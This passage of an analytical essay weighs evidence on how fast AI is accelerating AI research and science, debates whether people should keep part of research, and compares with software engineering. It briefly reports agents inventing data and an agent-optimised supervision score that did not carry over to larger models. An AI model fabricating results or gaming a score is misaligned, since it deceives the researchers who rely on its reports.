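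METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

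The result depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny suggests that this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it called the estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. But it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. One candidate is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed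 it to these models. A better training method raises benchmark scores whether people or agents came up with it, so we can't tell from the scores alone who did the research.

Readers can't check most of the case for the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers have some reason to be wary of what the company leaves out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible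 that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

So far, the pace seems to have doubled with people still in charge of the most important work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

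### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than that, as Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons: companies use more computing power, and researchers find better methods. Let $c$ be the growth rate from computing power and $m$ the growth rate from better methods, so that total progress is $c + m$. If total progress doubles while $c$ stays the same, the new rate from better methods must be

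$$m' = 2(c + m) - c = 2m + c.$$

That is $2 + c/m$ times the old rate, or 2.5 times if computing power used to contribute half as much as better methods, and 3 times if they contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore arrives at a speed-up of roughly 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

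Amdahl's law can turn this into an estimate of the human share. If agents do their part 50 times faster, an overall speed-up of 10 implies that people still do about 8% of the original work, which would be a remarkable change in under two years.

But small changes to the assumptions make a big difference. If labour matters twice as much as experiments, the required speed-up, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, is about 3 to 5 instead of 4 to 9. If progress is 1.4 times faster, as in METR's comparison across developers, it is about 3 even if labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes.

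The staff reports don't add much support. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up "very unlikely".

Anthropic's code output per engineer, which has grown eightfold, is a less subjective measure. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as fast, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's analysis replied that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. If so, much of the extra code wouldn't count as extra progress.

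But sceptics have recently underestimated the speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated about 2 times.

### How much people guided the discoveries of 2026

If the human share of science is shrinking generally, the year's most famous discoveries should show it. Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof-checking language Lean has confirmed the result. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). His account suggests that the balance can shift within a single project, with the person contributing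 most near the beginning, when there is a direction to choose.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof looks much more automated. In September, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to show that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. But in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the most important idea came from people, though the agents still did an enormous amount of work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A small team of people working with AI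 could evidently still compete with thousands of agents.

Biology has a similar dispute. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. In early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

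The number of agents and the hours they ran can't settle either dispute, because a single sentence from an expert can replace weeks of searching. King argues that the scientific record should preserve the prompts, the intermediate hypotheses and every human intervention. Without them, it may be impossible to tell a machine's discovery from a human discovery that a machine has reformulated.

### What the sceptics dispute

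Much of the scepticism is about whether using AI to improve AI will lead to runaway progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Each advance makes the next one harder to find, so better AI may be needed merely to maintain the current pace. Naam adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

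*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, reaches a related conclusion from the mathematics of growth. Progress can grow to infinity by a finite date only if the time between one generation of AI and the next rapidly approaches zero. That looks difficult as long as training a new model takes weeks or months. However, Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so.

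Neither argument gives much reason to expect that humans will keep their share of the research. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would cause an intelligence explosion. If it wouldn't, agents might still do nearly all the research while progress continued at an ordinary pace. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about.

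Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report came six weeks later and included scores from unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that these scores rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, which would still be a possible explanation if only public models were counted. He also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

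Naam's later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), challenges forecasts like Todd's more directly. Many of these forecasts rely on benchmarks that measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a person would need. Naam compares the benchmark estimates with data on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an agent that seems able to handle a 40-hour task could reliably handle only a little over an hour of real work. People would then have to divide projects into many more pieces and check each one, which would keep $h$ high.

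More agents might make up for this, but in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of them bring dramatic gains. The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against his view, at least in mathematics, where a computer can pick out the one correct proof from thousands of failed attempts.

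## The case against handing science over entirely

Other critics think people should keep part of science for themselves even if agents become able to do all of it well.

Many common complaints about agents, such as that they invent data, are about quality. They are reasons to wait for better agents, not to reject full automation. Critics say that even if fully automated research produced papers as reliable as those of a good laboratory, three things would still be missing: someone to answer for the results, someone who understands them and, after a generation, people with enough skill to judge them. One can be missing without the others. For example, a laboratory head can take responsibility for a proof without fully understanding it.

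### Who answers for a result

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI agent can't be an author, however much of the work it does. Their argument depends on the difference between causing something and deserving blame for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage, but we might blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise. Someone deserves blame only if they caused the harm, had a duty to avoid it, and are a moral agent, which means they understand moral duties and have an internal motivation to follow them. Resnik and colleagues think current AI agents can cause things but lack this understanding and motivation. They acknowledge that some philosophers require less of a moral agent, and that future systems might qualify.

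Responsibility therefore falls on the scientists who use agents. Resnik and colleagues say these scientists must oversee the agent, disclose what it did, and answer for the work after publication, which includes correcting the record and facing misconduct allegations if the agent fabricated data. A journal policy, *AI and authorship*, similarly holds human authors "solely accountable" and requires them to verify the citations, data, code and statistical claims that AI helped to produce. This is difficult for someone using Kosmos because it runs so much code.

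Human reports are trustworthy partly because someone can be blamed if they are wrong. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that scientists who publish unreliable work risk their reputations and careers, whereas an agent faces no consequences for an unreliable answer. This matters less for a tool with a long record of accuracy, such as a thermometer. Even then, if a flawed analysis leads a regulator to approve a harmful drug, someone has to retract the paper and explain what happened.

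Supervisors already sign work they didn't do themselves, and Resnik and colleagues advise scientists to treat an agent as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes. But they also note that we don't usually hold a laboratory head fully responsible for a student's misconduct. An agent can't take the blame as a student can, so a scientist who delegates to an agent is more exposed than one who delegates to a student, and has more reason to check the work.

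The philosopher Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, makes a more serious objection. Medical journal editors require every author to be accountable for all aspects of a paper, but in large collaborations often nobody can be. A data analyst may not understand the hypothesis, and the lead author can't vouch for every hospital's data. A rule that excludes AI on these grounds would also exclude many human authors. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop the requirement and perhaps accept AI authors, enforce it and stop listing many of the humans as authors, or ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. The third option would change current practice least and would still exclude AI.

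This last option shows how an agent differs from a distant colleague. In a human collaboration, each part of the work can have someone who answers for it, even if nobody can answer for the whole. If an agent replaces the data analyst, nobody answers for the analysis unless one of the remaining people takes responsibility for it.

It is less clear how much work taking responsibility involves. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing the output, so a signature alone isn't enough for them. US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness even if nobody intended to deceive. But *TRACE* (2026), a proposed standard for AI-assisted research, would let researchers delegate "governing actions" as well as ordinary tasks while remaining accountable. A scientist could presumably have one agent approve another's plan and still answer for the outcome.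 In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) focus on how people can stay meaningfully engaged, not just whether they are present.

Resnik and colleagues want people involved early and at crucial decision points. If agents have done nearly everything and no human qualifies as an author, Resnik and colleagues suggest that a person might qualify by auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. An audit may be valuable, but it seems backwards to add work so that a paper has an eligible author. They also accept that some kinds of research, such as molecular screening and carbon dating, might become highly automated. The argument from responsibility rules out research that no person checks, but not research in which one person reviews the work of a thousand agents, provided that the review is real. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific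 Discovery* (2026) predicts that liability for agents will fit mostly within current practice, but leaves open whether that practice can handle the volume.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

In mathematics, the main worry is about understanding. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the discipline's highest honours, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that AI companies treat these problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

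In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable proxy for what mathematicians really wanted, which was new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. If an AI system can produce the solution directly, the solution no longer shows that anyone understands more. The medallists add that supervisors often choose problems for the skills a student will develop by working on them. They also say that companies announce results too hastily to credit earlier work properly.

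The medallists think AI could accelerate genuine understanding, so their declaration doesn't call for keeping it out of mathematics. They wrote the declaration in about a week because they considered the matter urgent. Reconciling different points of view for the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI and mathematics, took several months (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). The medallists' text still attracted more than 7,200 signatories within five days, according to one of the responses in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

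Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who didn't sign the letter, agrees with much of it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. The attempt involved writing down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), taking the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and so on. Every number in the next row is 6. Gowers found that $n$th powers always lead to a constant row of $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but years later it made the formal teaching on the subject much easier to understand, a benefit that a child who had asked an agent for the proof would have missed.

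Gowers disagrees with the declaration about what mathematicians want. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. If this is right, automation could take more from some mathematicians than the declaration suggests, because solving problems is their goal rather than a means to understanding. Better explanations of a machine's proof wouldn't make up for losing the chance to solve the problem themselves.

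### Whether understanding can follow discovery

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists that understanding can come afterwards. In Proofs and Prompts, he argues that a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret what an AI system produces, as they sometimes do with human work. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully understand. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they don't fully understand.

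For any single theorem, this seems right. People can study a proof no matter who found it, and an agent can help by writing a clearer version or answering questions. The difficulty comes when proofs arrive faster than people can study them. The medallists also warn that AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who also responded to the declaration, explains why there may be too few. Departments count papers and citations, and hiring committees judge young mathematicians by their publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. A mathematician who spends two years making sense of a machine's proof may have little to show a hiring committee. But universities could change this, so automation need not cause the loss of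 understanding. The argument from understanding is a much stronger reason for people to study what agents discover, and to leave time for it, than to stop agents from making the discoveries.

### Losing the ability to judge

Scientists need skill to review an agent's paper or interpret its proof, and they have traditionally acquired that skill by doing research themselves. Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, worry that researchers who hand over literature review, data collection and analysis won't develop the familiarity they need to form hypotheses and interpret results. They cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training in them.

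Protein structures are a good example of the knowledge at stake. AI models can predict a protein's structure quickly, but structural biologists know to assume that every structure is probably wrong in some way and adjust their conclusions. Someone who had only seen the predictions might not think to make that adjustment.

The damage would also appear late. Today's senior scientists trained before agents existed, so a laboratory could automate its routine work and still have competent supervisors for another twenty years. The problem would come when trainees who had never done that work had to replace those supervisors.

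Direct evidence of such a loss is harder to find than arguments that it occurs. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, warns that scientists "risk losing the habit of thinking" and cites a study by Michael Gerlich that found a negative correlation between frequent AI use and critical thinking. But the correlation doesn't show that AI use weakens critical thinking, because people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. A better test would randomly assign trainees to learn a research task with or without an agent, then have all of them look for errors in new work without help. Even that test would measure little of the judgement that takes a career to develop.

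Nguyen replies that technology has always made skills obsolete. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem, and nobody mourns the skill now that satellites do the job. But a navigator whose satellite receiver fails will usually find out, because the coast isn't where it should be. Losing a skill is fairly safe if there is an independent way to tell whether the machine is right. In mathematics, a proof checker can do that. Aiken and colleagues point out that many research tasks have no answer key, and for those the scientist's judgement may be the only check. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, find agents most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion set in advance, and those are also the tasks where a loss of skill would matter least.

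### What 17 scientists told Ai2

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) is based on interviews about these issues with 17 researchers from the natural, applied and social sciences, whom Ai2 found through a network built in earlier surveys. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) adds that all of them were in the United States and that Ai2 considers the study exploratory. With so few people, the interviews can show what kinds of concern exist but not how common they are. Ai2 also builds research agents.

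Ai2 sorted the concerns into five dimensions of trust:

| Dimension | What it means for a scientist using an agent |
|---|---|
| Validation | Checking answers against the original publications and reproducing results |
| Privacy | Limiting who can see sensitive data, such as records of people in a study |
| Objectivity | Noticing bias, such as a search that finds only studies supporting a favoured idea |
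| Accountability | Knowing who must verify the findings and stand behind them |
| Transparency | Seeing which methods the agent used, which sources it left out and which files it opened |

A more accurate agent with tighter data controls and complete records could satisfy most of these demands. Accountability is the exception, because someone has to take responsibility for the findings no matter how good the agent is.

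The scientists were most willing to delegate time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration. Many hoped this would leave more time for fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. They disagreed about what else to delegate. One biologist wouldn't use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw a use for it in routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about showing it other people's unpublished work. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI systems can discuss might obstruct research on political violence.

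Some of them were also excited about faster progress, while others worried about whether human scientists would still have a role. An early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Ai2 suggests that the right choice depends on the person as well as the task. An experienced scientist may lose nothing by automating a familiar procedure that a trainee would benefit from doing alone. Judging by both person and task seems more useful than a fixed list of tasks for humans, though a laboratory under pressure to publish will be tempted to give the trainee's work to an agent too.

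### Hosseini's case against autonomous tools

Mohammad Hosseini, one of Resnik's co-authors, goes further and doubts that science needs autonomous agents at all. He disputes three arguments for them in a June newspaper article, *Does science need autonomous AI?* (Hosseini, 2026).

Hosseini argues that even if agents speed up discoveries, science will improve health only when it follows human values, which people dispute and can't easily translate into instructions for a machine. People who argue that agents save money often leave out the costs of development, environmental damage, human oversight and work that has to be redone. Hosseini also says we already know enough to act on urgent problems such as climate change and mainly need better policies. Agents also use a lot of energy and produce a lot of poor work that people have to sort through.

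The reply about costs is fair, but it is a reason to measure them better, and the results could favour agents in some fields. The climate reply is right that policy matters most, but research, such as work on better batteries, could make policy cheaper. The complaints about poor output and hidden costs would also weaken if agents improved.

Hosseini proposes a more interesting alternative called "AI in the loop", in which people do the research and AI systems verify and strengthen it. This would replace the arrangement in which agents do the research and "humans in the loop" check it. It would deal with all three losses, since people would still do the work, understand it and answer for it. It also suits agents' abilities, since they checked claims reliably in Maier's experiment when they could run the code. The drawback is that it would be slower than having agents do the research, because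 people would still do most of the work.

Hosseini thinks science is an inherently human activity, and fears that people who only check machines' work will lose control over what counts as science. That objection would apply however capable agents became. But someone who values science mainly for its results has little reason to accept it.

### What patients would lose by waiting

Patients are the clearest example of people who value science for its results. A cure is worth as much to them whether a person or an agent found it. Lotz and Wenzel argue more generally that a result's value can't be judged from AI's involvement alone. A treatment can also be useful before anyone understands it, as aspirin was for the decades when doctors prescribed it without knowing how it worked.

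In the liver fibrosis trial, a team that insisted on human choices and tested only Peltz's targets would have missed the two that worked. But people ran those tests, and any drug that reached patients would still need clinical trials, with doctors and volunteers who can ask who is responsible. Aiken and colleagues describe a workshop where even the experimental use of AI to write consent forms for such trials raised concerns about accuracy and accountability. Patients' interests are a strong reason to let agents make discoveries, but they give little reason to leave nobody responsible for testing those discoveries.

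The harder question is how much delay human involvement is worth. Suppose a laboratory project would take people ten years, and agents work 50 times faster. If people keep 5% of the work, enough for a serious review, the project takes a little over eight months. If they keep 30%, so that they also understand the work and train their students, it takes more than three years. The extra two and a half years would be very hard to justify for a treatment that people are dying without, unless they prevented serious mistakes. They might be worthwhile for a theorem in pure mathematics, where few people need the answer soon and understanding is much of the point.

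## Whether software development shows where science is going

Forecasters trying to judge how much scientific work people will keep doing have little experience to draw on outside programming, where agents arrived first. Google DeepMind points out that agents reshaped software engineering in barely a year and suggests that research may be next. This follows only if agents have taken over most of a programmer's work and if laboratories resemble software teams in the ways that made this possible.

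### From completing lines to working for hours

Before AI tools, programmers typed code into an editor, ran it and fixed what broke. Programmers save each set of related changes as a *commit*, which they can reverse later. They submit finished work as a *pull request* so that colleagues can review the changes and merge them into the shared code. From time to time, the team packages the code as a *release* for its users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces how AI tools have taken over more and more of this sequence.

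The first widely adopted AI coding tool was GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2022 and suggested code as the programmer typed. Programmers stopped typing much of the routine code, but they still controlled every line because nothing entered the file until they accepted it. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Programmers could now describe a problem and get back a whole function, or paste in an error message and get an explanation, so they wrote fewer first drafts. But the chatbot had no access to the project and couldn't run anything, so the programmer had to copy code back and forth, run it and report what went wrong.

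In early 2025, agents took over that copying and running. An agent could find the relevant files, edit several of them, run the tests and correct its own mistakes while the programmer watched and approved the changes. In May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that didn't need watching. A programmer assigns it a task, and it works on a remote computer until it has a pull request ready. The programmer only has to describe the task and review the changes. At Anthropic, agents now delegate hours of work to other agents, and one employee had gone about five months without writing any code.

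In March 2024, by METR's measure, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people around 12 hours, although *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the benchmark had few long tasks. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

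### How people and Claude divide the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what programmers still do. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

A model read the transcripts instead of a person, to protect users' privacy. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and execution decisions, such as which files to change. It then attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

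Suppose a biologist asks Claude for a script that removes duplicate samples, and specifies that two samples from the same patient count as duplicates. The biologist has made two planning decisions. If Claude then decides to keep the earlier sample of each pair, it has also made a planning decision, which could change the results.

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

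Sessions with more expert users succeeded more often. The strictest measure, verified success, required concrete evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above reached it in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Working in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

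This is encouraging for scientists who want to direct agents, since knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing how to code. It also suggests they don't need to be leading experts, because most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. But some knowledge of the field seems necessary. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. They all brainstormed equally well, but those whose skills were furthest from the field did 13% worse than its experts at carrying out the work.

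Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Claude may have been writing fewer bugs, it may have been fixing more of them during sessions that counted as building something new, or the newer users may have brought different work.

The study's weakest part is its reliance on a model to read the transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But the logs don't record who made each decision. The measures of expertise and success also overlap. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests count as evidence of success. The gap between novices and more expert users was smaller on the looser measure, at least partial success, which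 doesn't require that evidence. The rate was 77% for novices and 91–92% from intermediate level up.

The 70% figure has two further problems. It counts every decision equally, although choosing what to build matters far more than choosing which file to edit. It also covers only interactive sessions, where a person is present by definition. Anthropic left out automated use, which is a substantial share of activity and presumably involves fewer human decisions.

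### How much faster programmers have become

Anthropic's engineers have handed more of their coding to AI than most. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

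Kwa calculates how much wordier code could inflate estimates of productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with anything else, writing eight times as much code makes them about $\sqrt{8} = 2.8$ times as productive. But in METR's first trial of coding tools, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, adjusting for it reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and researchers are only about twice as productive.

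That first trial, in early 2025, is famous for finding that sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% among the returning developers and by 4% among the new ones. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so either group might have had no speed-up.

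The trial probably missed the largest gains. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% admitted holding back particular tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These are the tasks they had most reason to hold back. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than its estimates and is redesigning the experiment.

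METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason for the gap is that people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

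### More code, but few more releases

Finished software has increased much less than code. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools (completion, supervised agents and unsupervised agents) was associated with 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but only 1.3 times as many releases.

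Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to ship. If the previous stage produces $A$ times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces $G$ times as much, where

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ measures how heavily a stage depends on the output it receives, and $\sigma$ measures how easily that output can substitute for human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate that $\sigma$ is 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the code increases the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten increases it by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more, because the work people still do limits the gain, as in Amdahl's law.

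The extra software didn't attract more use either. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The study can't show whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. It also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, and the paper warns that the numbers may not carry over to other fields.

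Code review accounts for some of the lost speed. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. At firms using coding agents, time spent reviewing pull requests rose by 49%, while the volume of code rose by no more than 30%, according to *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026). Formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%, so the new code apparently also needed more correction.

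Reviewers are also reading less closely. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Although 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Review capacity was named as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software by 45%. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that people can't keep up. But AI review may not be enough to solve the problem. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no association between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up.

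Programmers therefore write less code themselves and read much more of it. If science follows the same path, scientists can expect to spend more time reviewing analyses by agents and other people, often without the tests that programmers rely on.

### What software has that research often lacks

Programmers write *automatic tests*, small programs that check whether other programs behave as intended. An agent can change a function, run hundreds of tests and see within a minute which ones failed. Automatic checks also help companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, which requires a reliable way to score the attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as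 it is for a new research direction. So where tests are missing, agents' mistakes are harder to catch, and it is harder for companies to train agents to make fewer of them.

Scientific software can have tests too, but they only show that the program does what its author intended. A script for calculating growth rates could pass every test even if the thermometer in the incubator was broken. Even an automatic score for the research itself can mislead. Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

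Cheap, fast feedback makes an unreliable agent useful. If one attempt in ten works, the agent will need about ten minutes on average when each test takes a minute, but about ten months when each takes a month, and the laboratory will probably give up long before then.

Software mistakes are also usually reversible. If a commit breaks something, the team can go back to the previous version. A scientist can rerun a bad analysis, but can't recover a tissue sample after using it up. Some software mistakes are hard to undo too, and companies treat the changes that risk them differently. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told VentureBeat that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, but that an engineer who knows the area should review any change to payments or databases. Laboratories could adopt the same rule, though they would have to send a larger share of their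 decisions to a person.

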